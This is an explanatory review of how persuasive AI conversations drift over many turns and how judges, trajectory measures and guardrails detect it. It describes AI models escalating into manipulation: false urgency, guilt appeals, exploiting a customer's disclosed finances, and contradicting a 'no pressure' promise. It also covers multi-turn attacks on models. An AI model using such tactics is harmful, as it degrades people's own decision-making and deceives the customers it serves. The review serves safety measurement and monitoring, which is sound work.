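# Gradual Goal Drift in Long Persuasive AI Conversations and How to Detect It

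## What drift means in a persuasive conversation

Goal drift is a growing gap between what people asked a language model to do, within the limits they set, and what the model is doing. In a persuasive conversation, the gap can grow over many replies without any single reply looking like a clear departure from the instructions. Suppose a shop instructs the chat assistant on its website to recommend a water filter and be honest about it. The model's first replies cover the price, the laboratory results and the cost of new cartridges. Then the customer hesitates, and eight replies later the model writes that a caring parent would not leave this until next month and that the price goes up at midnight, although the shop has planned no increase.

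*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models as salespeople, includes a conversation similar to this one. A model tries to sell a fitness tracker to a simulated customer, who sees little use for it and ends the first session by promising to think about it. The model's input for the second session includes the whole first session. The model opens with a discount that lasts only this week. When the customer remains unconvinced, the model replies that many hesitant buyers ended up happy. The customer calls this pushy, and the model promises "no pressure" but adds in the same message that stock is limited and the price may rise. The customer asks it to stop, and the benchmark's score for the sale falls from 4.74 to 3.80 out of 10. The model had already offered a special rate "today" in its first pitch, but its sales pressure became more frequent and less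 responsive to the customer's answers. That change is harder to identify than a switch from honest to dishonest selling.

### How a transcript shapes the next reply

An ordinary conversation changes a model's input but not its weights, the numerical settings fixed in training that determine how it turns input into output. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. An option still in beta lets the server store the history for a few minutes, but the model still depends on that text. OpenAI's *conversation state* describes the same method, in which the developer appends the model's last output to the next request.

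In symbols, let *s* be the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. Let *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on be the messages from the other side, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on the model's replies. The model then draws its reply at point *t* from the distribution

*p*(*a*ₜ | *s*, *u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, …, *u*ₜ).

The function *p* is the same at the second reply and the twentieth, but by the twentieth the condition on the right contains nineteen of the model's own messages. If some of them apply pressure, the model is continuing a text that already contains that pressure. The assistant messages in a history need not come from the model. According to Anthropic's guide, developers may insert synthetic ones, and researchers use this in context conditioning, an experiment in which they give a model a prepared history and observe how it continues.

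*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. The study took finished conversations in which users had revealed a task piece by piece, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", and replayed the same user messages. The tasks included mathematics, programming and database queries. Across 2,973 conversations, the final answers improved by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller subset, placeholders as long as the original replies gave nearly the same gain as short ones, so the improvement came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening them.

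The researchers then blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations chosen for their poor outcomes. In 63.7% of these, at least one blanking improved the result, though most blankings changed nothing. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly found that models answering real users often did about as well without their earlier replies, and that removing those replies recovered some lost performance in multi-turn mathematics. Neither study concerns persuasion, but together they make it plausible that a few earlier messages can make a conversation go wrong, and they are evidence against the idea that every added message makes the model perform worse.

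### Persuasion and manipulation

The persuader is the model that aims to change someone's belief or action, whether an operator assigned that aim or the model adopted it during the conversation. The target is the real or simulated person the persuader tries to influence. A turn is one message from either side, and the trajectory is the full sequence of turns. Some tactics exist only at the level of the trajectory. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging among the common forms of manipulation, and nagging takes repeated messages.

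*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for telling them apart, which is that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny, whereas manipulation circumvents or weakens the target's ability to scrutinise. By this test, citing the water filter's laboratory results is rational persuasion,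 because a customer who checks them has more reason to buy, and the midnight deadline is manipulation, because it works only on a customer who does not check it.

Guilt fits less neatly, because a customer can see that the assistant is trying to make them feel guilty and still give in. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby between influence that bypasses reason, by operating outside a person's awareness, and influence that counters it, by stirring a feeling the person notices but that pulls against their considered judgement. A manipulative cue is a recognisable move of either kind, such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt.

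Definitions also differ on whether manipulation has to end badly. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that gives facts for a health decision with one that uses fear to press for an ill-informed choice, and defines harmful manipulation partly by the harmful choice. Akbulut and colleagues treat the process of manipulation as a harm in itself, whatever the target ends up doing. The process view is more useful for studying drift because an observer can examine the means of persuasion in every message, while the outcome often appears only at the end.

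*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) accepts that guilt-tripping someone into a donation bypasses reason, but objects that defining manipulation by this criterion misses some cases and includes innocent ones. For example, people usually accept testimony from a source they trust without conscious reasoning and without anyone manipulating them. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who uses both sound medical evidence and body shaming to persuade a client.

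Researchers therefore use narrower working rules. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates ordinary salesmanship, which argues from the merits of the options, from an "exploitative push", which uses something the customer has disclosed as a reason to take the operator's option, decide now or stop asking others. In one case, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. Under a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Merely expressing sympathy about those finances would not count as exploitation. Even with this rule, two human annotators agreed less on whether a reply was exploitative (0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it was pushing an option at all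 (0.90). Because every conversation consisted of one customer message and one reply, the experiment shows manipulation caused by the instruction rather than by drift.

### Three forms of drift

The term "goal drift" came into this field from work on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. They study only the model's behaviour at inference time, when it is running rather than training, and make no claim about what happens inside it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, use essentially the same definition.

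That definition is a little too narrow for persuasion. A salesperson who starts lying is still pursuing the sale as hard as ever, so a measure of distance from the goal would miss the change. But instructions usually include limits as well as a goal. Under Su and colleagues' sales script, for example, the model must avoid fabrication and politely say so when the product fits the customer badly. Once the limits count as part of the task, drift in a persuasive conversation takes three forms. The examples below continue the water filter case, and in each the customer gives no new facts between the two replies.

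| Form | Early reply | Later reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical escalation | "It removes most of the lead. The test report is on the product page." | "Could you forgive yourself if the children fell ill? The price goes up at midnight." |
| Stance drift | "Your water is within legal limits, so the benefit is probably small." | "Your water is not safe to drink without a filter." |
| Goal loss | "I'd recommend the filter, since your pipes are old." | "Bottled water it is, then! Which brand do you like?" |

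In tactical escalation, a model keeps the same goal but pursues it by increasingly manipulative or coercive means. The change must be relative to the model's own earlier conduct and not called for by its instructions, so a model that manipulates from the outset on its operator's orders has not drifted. *EvoEmo* (2025), a study of price negotiation between models, provides clear examples of escalated tactics, including a seller's threat that the price would rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds. However, the sellers learned this tactic through an optimisation procedure that rewarded high payoffs, so the study does not show whether a model would adopt it unprompted during a single conversation.

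Stance drift is a change in the position a model states, without new evidence to justify it. The position may harden, as in the table, or reverse. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, supply a formal version of the underlying idea. If *x* is a question and *c* the accumulated context, a belief shift is a difference between *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅), the distribution of answers with no context, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), the distribution with it. They define a shift in behaviour in the same way, with the choice of an action in place of an answer, because a model may announce a new view without acting on it, or the reverse. Their definition covers any change, well founded or not, so stance drift is the narrower notion. (The authors of *Stance Drift* (2026) use the phrase differently, for a model's failure to preserve a position when it helps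 people to communicate.)

Goal loss means that the model stops pursuing its assigned goal, either by going off topic or by coming to agree with the target. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes one form of this in conversations between two models. A model booking a hotel room for a customer begins to talk like the hotel and proposes a package itself, which the hotel's model then accepts. The booking goes through, so a check for completed deals would record a success.

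The forms of drift can overlap. A persuader that is told to defend a claim but ends up denying it has both changed its stated position and lost its goal. For this reason, *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), a study of models that try to shift each other's opinions, distinguishes three outcomes: persuading the counterpart, persisting in an assigned role, and accommodating the counterpart. These outcomes can move in different directions, and a large shift in the supposed persuader's own position does not show that it has persuaded anyone.

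Drift does not have to accumulate. *Drift No More?* (2025) defines context drift as gradual deviation from goal-consistent intent over turns and reports that, contrary to the usual picture, this deviation did not grow without limit in its experiments. Menon and colleagues score each step separately, so an agent's score returns to zero if it strays and then comes back to its goal. A persuader's tactics can ease off after a peak, and it can recover its position.

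### Ordinary adaptation and justified changes of mind

A good persuader changes what it does during a conversation, and most of that change is harmless. In another conversation from Su and colleagues, a customer wants running shoes for marathon training. The model, DeepSeek-Chat, first asks how many miles the customer runs each week and on what terrain, then recommends a shoe based on the answers, and only then offers to place the order. A monitor that treated any increase in sales talk as a warning sign would flag this conversation, even though the offer follows from what the customer said. The benchmark gave the conversation 8.5 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for one in which GPT-4o kept asking questions and never made an offer. Su and colleagues add that DeepSeek-Chat also invented plausible details absent from its script, so a conversation can progress sensibly without being honest.

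Dropping a recommendation can also be ordinary behavior. It may be exactly what the operator asked for if the script tells the model to admit a poor fit, though the same words would amount to goal loss if the model had been instructed to keep arguing. An apparent retreat is sometimes a tactic. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation over several turns, includes feigned concessions on side issues that hide the real objective. Classifying a change in conduct therefore requires looking at both the model's instructions and the trajectory of the conversation.

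A justified change of mind differs from stance drift in its cause. If the customer sends a laboratory report showing no lead in the tap water, the model has good reason to withdraw its recommendation. If the customer repeats "I don't believe you" four times, that shows the customer is stubborn but provides no evidence about the water. An observer can ask whether the new material would change the mind of a competent reader seeing it for the first time, though this test will not settle every case. Geng and colleagues asked models the same political questions before and after having them read long texts by political authors. A one-sided book contains real arguments, so some change in the answers may be reasonable, but there is no agreed way to measure how much.

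### Accepting a task and carrying it out

When a user asks a model to persuade someone, the model first accepts or declines the task with only the request as input. It generates each later reply from a longer transcript, which by then contains the target's doubts, the model's earlier attempts and perhaps the failure of its honest arguments. Accepting the task therefore does not settle which tactics the model will use at the tenth reply. It may still influence them, much as people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one later (the foot-in-the-door effect), but this needs testing.

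Refusal tests, a common way to check a model's safety, measure whether a model accepts a task but not how it carries the task out. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored the two separately. Human reviewers decided whether each of eight models had refused an unethical persuasion task. When a model accepted, another language model rated its use of 15 unethical strategies, including guilt-tripping and false scarcity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most reliably but still used such strategies heavily in the tasks it accepted. The models' strategy scores are not fully comparable, because each model was rated only on the tasks it failed to refuse. The limits of refusal tests are clearer in the study's 100 ethically neutral tasks. A model has no reason to refuse a request to talk a friend into a different restaurant, so any manipulation can appear only in how it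 carries out the request. The ratings describe each conversation as a whole, so they cannot show whether the tactics grew worse from one turn to the next.

A language model in that rating role is called an LLM judge. It receives a transcript or a single message and a scoring guide, and returns a label or a number. Judges make it affordable to score thousands of conversations, but Su and colleagues warn that style, length and persuasive framing can inflate their ratings, so researchers check a sample by hand. Liu and colleagues did this and found 92.6% of their judge's assessments accurate.

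## Scoring single replies and scoring whole conversations

To measure drift, researchers first have to decide what the judge will score. They can give it each reply on its own, each reply with the messages before it, or the whole finished conversation. With each option, the judge can detect some forms of drift but not others.

### Three units of scoring

A judge that receives only one reply can detect moves that are manipulative in almost any setting, such as an open threat, but not moves that depend on earlier messages. In the water filter conversation, "Have you had a chance to think about it?" is polite the first time and nagging the fifth time. The judge also can't detect stance drift, because it can't see that "Your water is not safe to drink" contradicts the earlier message that called the benefit small.

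Giving the judge the conversation history solves this problem. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in its tests of models that handle both images and text. The judge receives the full conversation but scores only the final reply, with instructions to lower the score if the model has missed a shift from harmless requests to harmful ones. However, the score then no longer describes the reply alone. The same reply may score 2 after a friendly exchange and 6 after an aggressive one, so scores could rise because the transcript is growing rather than because the replies are changing. Researchers can check for this by placing a late reply after a neutral transcript and having the judge score it again.

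A single score for the whole conversation can cover patterns such as nagging, or a promise of "no pressure" followed by more pressure. But it cannot show when the AI's conduct changed, or in which direction. It also depends on how the judge weighs good replies against bad ones. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most severe reply determines the label, even if a later reply is safe. Without such a rule, a judge might average the replies or give most weight to the ending.

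*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to score 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. LLM judges rated concerning behaviour from 1 to 10, once for each exchange and once for the whole conversation. The average of the exchange scores correlated with the conversation score at 0.87. The two methods therefore largely agree on how bad a conversation was, but averaging the exchange scores discards their order.

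Scores for single exchanges are also noisy. When clinicians rated exchanges from these conversations, two clinicians' ratings correlated at only 0.41, and a clinician's ratings correlated with the LLM judge's at 0.49. LLM judges also have trouble with fine scales, so a change of one point between two replies means little by itself.

### Measures of a trajectory

Suppose a conversation contains *n* replies and the judge gives reply *t* a manipulation score *x*ₜ from 0 to 10. Let *c* be the score at which a reply counts as a failure. The main measures are below, where *x̄* is the average score and *t̄* is the average position, (*n* + 1)/2.

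| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | *x̄* = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n* | Order, and one severe reply among many mild ones |
| Worst turn | max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Order, and how often bad replies occur |
| Any-turn failure | 1 if the worst turn is at least *c*, otherwise 0 | Order, number and severity of failures |
| Slope | Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*x*ₜ − *x̄*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)² | The overall level, and rises that later reverse |
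| First crossing | the smallest *t* for which *x*ₜ ≥ *c* | Everything after the first failure |
| Survival | *S*(*t*) = share of conversations with no failure in replies 1 to *t* | Recovery, and the course of any one conversation |

The slope of the straight line that best fits the scores is the average change in score per reply. For six replies that score 0, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7, the average position is 3.5. The numerator is 24.5 and the denominator is 17.5, so the slope is 1.4 points per reply. The next table compares this conversation with two others that have the same six scores in a different order, with the failure threshold set at 5.

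| Scores in order | Mean | Worst turn | Slope | First crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2.83 | 7 | 1.40 | reply 5 |
| 7, 1, 5, 0, 3, 1 | 2.83 | 7 | −0.83 | reply 1 |
| 0, 3, 7, 5, 1, 1 | 2.83 | 7 | −0.09 | reply 3 |

Only the first row looks like tactical escalation. In the second, the model opens with its most manipulative message and then mostly eases off. In the third, it escalates quickly and then recovers, which barely shows up in the slope. Real conversations take similar shapes. When Weilnhammer and colleagues grouped their 810 conversations by how the scores changed over time, they found four patterns: scores stayed low, rose gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Reporting only an average slope would blend all four.

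The slope also depends on when a conversation ends. Suppose each of a model's replies has the same small chance of scoring 7 and otherwise scores 0. If a researcher stops each conversation at the first 7, every conversation that reaches a 7 after the first reply will have a positive slope, even though the model never changed. Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated user could end a conversation once it judged that the chatbot had failed, so some of the rise in scores within their conversations may come from this stopping rule.

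Survival needs care when conversations differ in length. A conversation that ends after three replies provides no evidence about what the fourth would have been. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from medical statistics, deals with this by multiplying the chances of getting through each reply:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*r*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*r*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*r*ₜ)

Here *r*ⱼ is the number of conversations that reach reply *j* without an earlier failure, and *d*ⱼ is the number that fail there. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at the first reply, 30 others end there without failing, and 6 of the remaining 60 fail at the second. Survival after two replies is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting all 84 conversations with no recorded failure as survivors would overstate it at 84%. The estimate is valid only if the conversations that ended early would have failed at the same rate as the rest had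 they continued. This is doubtful in persuasion, because a customer may leave just when the pressure starts to build.

The ratio *d*ₜ/*r*ₜ, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that a conversation that has not yet failed will fail at reply *t*. It can show when failures happen, which a final failure rate does not. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) plotted the hazard for a test of patience in which a model plays a character who can wait or eat at each simulated minute. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite it peaked in the first two or three minutes, and for Llama-3.1-8B it rose early and again after minute 14.

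Hazards also allow comparisons between groups. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied survival analysis to conversations under adversarial attack. The quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift lasted a median of 4.2 rounds before becoming inconsistent, compared with at least 7.8 for those with little drift. Depending on the statistical model, the high-drift group's hazard was 1.87 to 2.67 times as high. Because drift accumulates during the conversation, both measures describe the same trajectory, and the comparison does not establish that one caused the other.

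None of these measures requires a particular scoring scale. Arike and colleagues, for instance, use a formula based on how a simulated trading agent invests.

### Why longer conversations fail more often

Many studies report that more conversations contain a failure as the number of replies grows. This would happen even if the model's behavior never changed. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in *t* replies is 1 − 0.95ᵗ, which is 5% for one reply, 14% for three, 30% for seven and 40% for ten. The hazard, which is the chance that a reply fails when no earlier reply has, stays at 5%. A rising hazard is therefore better evidence of drift than a rising share of conversations with a failure.

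The hazard can also mislead in the other direction, by falling when no individual conversation has become safer. Suppose half of all conversations carry a 10% risk per reply and the other half carry none. The first reply still fails 5% of the time on average. Over ten replies, only 33% of conversations fail, and by the tenth reply the hazard among those still running has dropped to about 2.8%, because many of the higher-risk conversations have already failed.

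### Failure rates by length in CompanionSafe

Liao and colleagues report unusually clear failure rates by conversation length. They tested ten models in the role of an AI companion, such as a friend or romantic partner. Another model played the user, following a profile and a scenario written to bring out one specific harmful behaviour. There were 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm, one of which is manipulation, including gaslighting, induced guilt and pressure to spend money. The tested model received only a description of its character and the dialogue so far.

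For each model, the researchers generated all 1,300 dialogues separately at one, three, five and seven turns, so a seven-turn dialogue is a new conversation, not an extended five-turn one. A turn is a user message and the reply to it. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled a dialogue unsafe if any reply showed the harmful behaviour, so the failure rate is the share of dialogues with at least one such reply. On a sample of 390 dialogues, the judge's labels agreed closely with human ones (0.95 out of 1). The researchers excluded the 1.58% of 52,000 attempted dialogues that ended early because a safety filter stopped the simulated user.

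The table gives the average and four of the ten models. The last column is a projection that assumes each model's one-turn failure rate applies independently to all seven replies.

| Unsafe dialogues (%) | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns | 7 turns, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 9.80 | 19.71 | 25.08 | 28.14 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24 | 3.50 | 5.09 | 5.39 | 8 |
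| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49 | 6.98 | 8.21 | 8.12 | 22 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63 | 10.30 | 14.78 | 18.45 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02 | 40.49 | 51.30 | 57.91 | 84 |

The average failure rate almost triples between one turn and seven, and it rises at every step for eight of the ten models. But the increase is smaller than a constant risk per turn would produce. Only MiniMax-M3 ends up above its constant-risk projection, and only slightly. The results therefore give no evidence that the models' conduct worsened as the conversations went on. They don't rule it out either, because some settings are probably much more likely to produce a failure than others, which would pull the totals below the projection.

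Liao and colleagues also reported that 16.42% of unsafe seven-turn dialogues first became unsafe at the first reply and 43.56% only after the third. These figures probably place the failures too late. They imply that about 4.6% of all seven-turn dialogues failed at the first reply, compared with 9.80% of one-turn dialogues, although both kinds start in the same way. One likely reason is that the judge needed to quote only one offending reply and may have quoted a later, more serious one.

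The simulated user is also likely to push harder as the conversation gets longer, because its instructions say to "keep advancing the pressure" when the companion deflects or tries to calm the situation, and not to repeat the same request. How hard it pushes depends on the model playing the user. In a smaller comparison, the overall failure rate was 5.13% with GPT-4o mini in that role and 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The main experiment used Gemini because it exposed the most failures. That choice makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure.

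The researchers then used the unsafe dialogues to train a guardrail, a separate model that checks replies for harm. For each unsafe dialogue, they found the first reply the judge had quoted. They labeled the transcript through that reply as unsafe and the transcript ending one reply earlier as safe. Training on these pairs teaches the guardrail to detect where a conversation goes wrong. They trained Llama-Guard-3-8B, an existing safety classifier, on 16,846 examples and held back 857 for testing.

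The resulting model, CompanionGuard, classified 73.51% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46.67% for the original classifier under the same safety policy. A version trained on complete dialogues wrongly flagged 45.90% of the safe examples, and cutting the transcripts at the first failure reduced this to 27.05%. That false alarm rate is still high enough that a runtime monitor built on the model would need a sensible rule for when to raise an alarm.

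Manipulation remained hard to identify. CompanionGuard reached an F1 of 46.15 for this category, compared with 36.00 for the best general-purpose model. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score from 0 to 100. The training labels came from the LLM judge, and if that judge often quoted a later failure instead of the first, some of the "safe" transcripts already contained a failure.

### Whole-dialogue measures in SaFeR-Steer

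Hu and colleagues apply several trajectory measures to the same conversations. They trained two versions of the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to stay safe under attacks spread over several turns. Their benchmark has 3,227 dialogues of up to ten turns. A judge scores the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, and the worst turn is the one with the lowest score.

| Measure | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
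|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with any unsafe reply | 82.06% | 32.18% | 67.85% | 28.21% |
| Dialogues with an unsafe final reply | 55.65% | 2.55% | 44.31% | 3.37% |
| Average worst score | −1.23 | 1.31 | −0.62 | 1.54 |
| Survival through turn 8 | 5.98% | 67.66% | 12.91% | 71.22% |

Training helped on every measure, but the trained models look very different in safety depending on the measure used. Almost a third of the smaller model's dialogues still contained an unsafe reply, but fewer than 3% ended with one, so checking only the last reply would have missed nearly all of these failures. Hu and colleagues' main safety measure, the share of dialogues whose average score reaches 2.8, rose from 24.66% to 64.89% for the larger model.

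The survival figures depend on an odd threshold. A reply counts as a failure if it scores below 2, but under the judge's instructions a bare refusal scores 0 and a plain "no" without further help scores 1. A curt but harmless answer can therefore end a dialogue's survival. The researchers also tried other thresholds, and the improvement remained when only negative scores, which the instructions reserve for harmful content, counted as failures. Survival through turn 10 was then 9% for the original model and 80% after training.

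The training itself uses a trajectory measure. After each practice dialogue, the model receives a reward of

*R* = λ × (lowest turn reward) + (1 − λ) × (average turn reward),

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Including the lowest value prevents many good replies from hiding a bad one. When the researchers removed this formula from the training of the smaller model, its main safety measure fell from 55.54% to 51.09%. Both parts of the formula ignore order, though, so a model that deteriorates steadily receives the same reward as one that improves by the same amount.

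Here too, attacks grow stronger as the dialogue gets longer, and Hu and colleagues attribute the models' poorer results in long dialogues to both factors together. In one example, the user first asks what an image of a hooded figure shows, then how such a person would break into a database, then how they would avoid detection. The later questions are more dangerous in themselves, so a model could fail on them even if its earlier answers had no influence. The survival curve therefore partly reflects where the dangerous questions appear in each dialogue.

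Results on SafeMT, a separate benchmark, are also evidence against treating length as the cause. The untrained 3B model failed in 25.55% of two-turn dialogues, 41.85% of those with four turns, 38.40% with six and 33.50% with eight. If each extra turn simply made the model less safe, the failure rate should not fall after four turns.

### Testing whether the history matters

To separate the history from the latest message, researchers can hold that message fixed and change what comes before it. Let *u* be the target's latest message, *h* the real history and *h*₀ an empty or neutral one. The effect of the history on the next reply's average score is

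*D* = E[*x* | *h*, *u*] − E[*x* | *h*₀, *u*].

If *D* is near zero, the latest message explains the model's behavior. If *D* is positive and grows as the history gets longer, the earlier conversation is making the replies more manipulative.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, ran a test of this kind on factual questions. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman then measured the gap between the probability the model gave to the wrong answer and the probability it gave in a clean conversation. After the user asked it to ignore the pressure, Mistral-7B still had a gap of 0.247 on questions about common misconceptions and 0.659 on harder questions from many fields. Qwen2.5-14B's gap was small on the first set and 0.272 on the second. Further controls ruled out dialogue length and the mere mention of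 the wrong answer as explanations.

The study tested seven models on two sets of questions, for 14 combinations. Instructions that left the pressure in the transcript, such as a retraction by the user, restored normal answers in only two or three combinations. Deleting the history restored them in all 14. This was almost guaranteed, because deletion makes the input nearly the same as in the clean conversation, but it confirms that the lasting effect comes from the transcript.

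The same idea works for slopes. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) describes an experiment with 200 sessions in which a model answers a fixed series of questions in the role of a therapy client or an interviewee. Some sessions are one continuous conversation, and in others each question starts a new conversation. Any slope in the second group must come from the order of the questions, since no history builds up. Subtracting that slope from the slope in the continuous sessions estimates what the history adds. This is harder in persuasion because a late message such as "You said that already" makes no sense without the earlier ones.

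Giving the model a full conversation with someone else's replies in place of its own avoids that problem. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) gave nine models either their own earlier answers or the correct ones. Across all prompts, the correct history did not significantly change one measure of overlap with the correct text. Under one overly detailed prompt, however, the models' output collapsed when they continued from their own answers and recovered with the correct ones. One model replied "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff, but produced it when given the correct history. The swap also lowered the score for avoiding invented content from 2.9 to 2.4. The equivalent test for a persuader would replace its manipulative replies with honest ones and compare what it writes next.

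In their mental health conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues similarly took the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour, replaced it with a safer version and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning, by an average of 0.41 points, than in a parallel run that kept the original, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later. This is good evidence that one bad reply makes further bad replies more likely, but it does not isolate the effect on the chatbot, because the simulated user was also responding to a different conversation. In a second experiment, rewriting the user's message just before the bad reply also made the chatbot's answer safer.

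The parallel run without edits is essential in such experiments because many conversations chosen for going badly will go better on a second attempt, whatever the edit. Li and colleagues, who blanked single replies in failed task conversations, checked for this by also rerunning 40 of them without edits. Blanking a reply still improved the score by 0.085 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 219 edits, 57 helped, 35 did harm and the rest changed nothing. Even with the models' random variation switched off, only 43 of 60 selected edits had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

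The remaining control is a fixed script for the user. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, includes six three-turn scenarios in which every model receives the same user messages. It also tried a simulated user that responded freely, but an audit found that the simulator had invented facts and referred to the answer key. The benchmark scores exclude those conversations.

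A simulated patient that follows a script can still apply rising pressure. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared scripted and adaptive patients in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with three chatbots. The scripted patient made growing demands along a planned path regardless of the answers, while the adaptive patient looked for weaknesses in each answer and pressed on them. The chatbots overstepped a boundary, for example by promising that everything would certainly be fine, in 87.3% of conversations with the scripted patient and 88% with the adaptive one. But in the conversations where this happened, it first happened after an average of 9.21 exchanges with the scripted patient and 4.64 with the adaptive one.

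The any-turn failure rate does not show this difference. The time of first crossing depends as much on the simulated patient's tactics as on the chatbot's tendencies. Both patients also became more demanding over time, so neither condition isolates the effect of conversation length. A stricter test for a persuader would have the target repeat the same mild doubt, word for word, at the second, fifth and tenth exchanges.

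## Commitment and foot-in-the-door effects in people and in models

The experiments that delete or replace a model's earlier replies show that those replies can influence its later ones. Social psychologists have studied how people's earlier choices affect their later ones since the 1960s. Their work suggests how a persuader that begins with mild tactics might come to use harsher ones, though some of the human explanations don't apply to a language model.

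### Compliance experiments with people

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without pressure*, ran the two experiments that established the foot-in-the-door effect. In the first, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about their household soaps. Three days later they called again with a much larger request, to let five or six men into the house for two hours to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of women who had received no earlier call. In another group, the women agreed to answer the questions but the caller did not ask them, and 33.3% later accepted the large request. Carrying out the small request therefore seems to have mattered more than agreeing to it, although each group had only 36 women.

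In the second experiment, the small request was to display a small sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked to put a large, badly lettered sign about careful driving in the front garden. Of the people who had received no earlier request, 16.7% agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display the small safe-driving sign. When the first request differed from the second in topic, task or both, about 48% agreed. A wish to be consistent about one topic does not easily explain why signing a petition about scenery made people more willing to help a stranger with road safety. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request may come to see themselves as people who help with such things.

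The low-ball procedure conceals a drawback until the person has agreed, instead of starting with a smaller request. Cialdini, Cacioppo and colleagues (1978), in *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance*, asked students to take part in a psychology study that began at 7 a.m. When the caller mentioned the hour at the start, 31% agreed and 24% turned up. When the caller mentioned it only after the student had said yes, 56% still agreed and 53% turned up.

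Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, studied what people do when their own decision goes badly. Business students played an executive who invests research money in one of two company divisions. Those who had chosen a division and then learned that it was doing poorly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who had not made the first choice, or whose choice had turned out well, gave between $8 million and $10 million. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. A persuader whose honest arguments have failed is in a similar situation when deciding what to write next.

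### Rival explanations and the size of the effects

According to self-perception theory, people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing what they do, so a woman who has put up a safety sign concludes that she supports such causes. A consistency account adds that people dislike contradicting what they have said or done. The sunk cost explanation is that people continue because they have already spent money or effort they cannot get back. *Vicarious Entrapment*, a paper on escalation between people, describes a self-justification account, in which failure threatens people's good opinion of themselves, so they invest more in the hope of proving the original decision right. In line with this, the paper cites several studies in which escalation shrank when the decision-maker was not personally responsible for the first choice.

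No single explanation fits all the experiments. Sunk costs cannot explain the sign experiment, because signing a petition takes almost no effort, or the telephone experiment, because students who have just said yes have not yet given up any sleep. Burger and Caputo (2015) reviewed the research on low-balling and concluded that the three explanations they considered probably all contribute.

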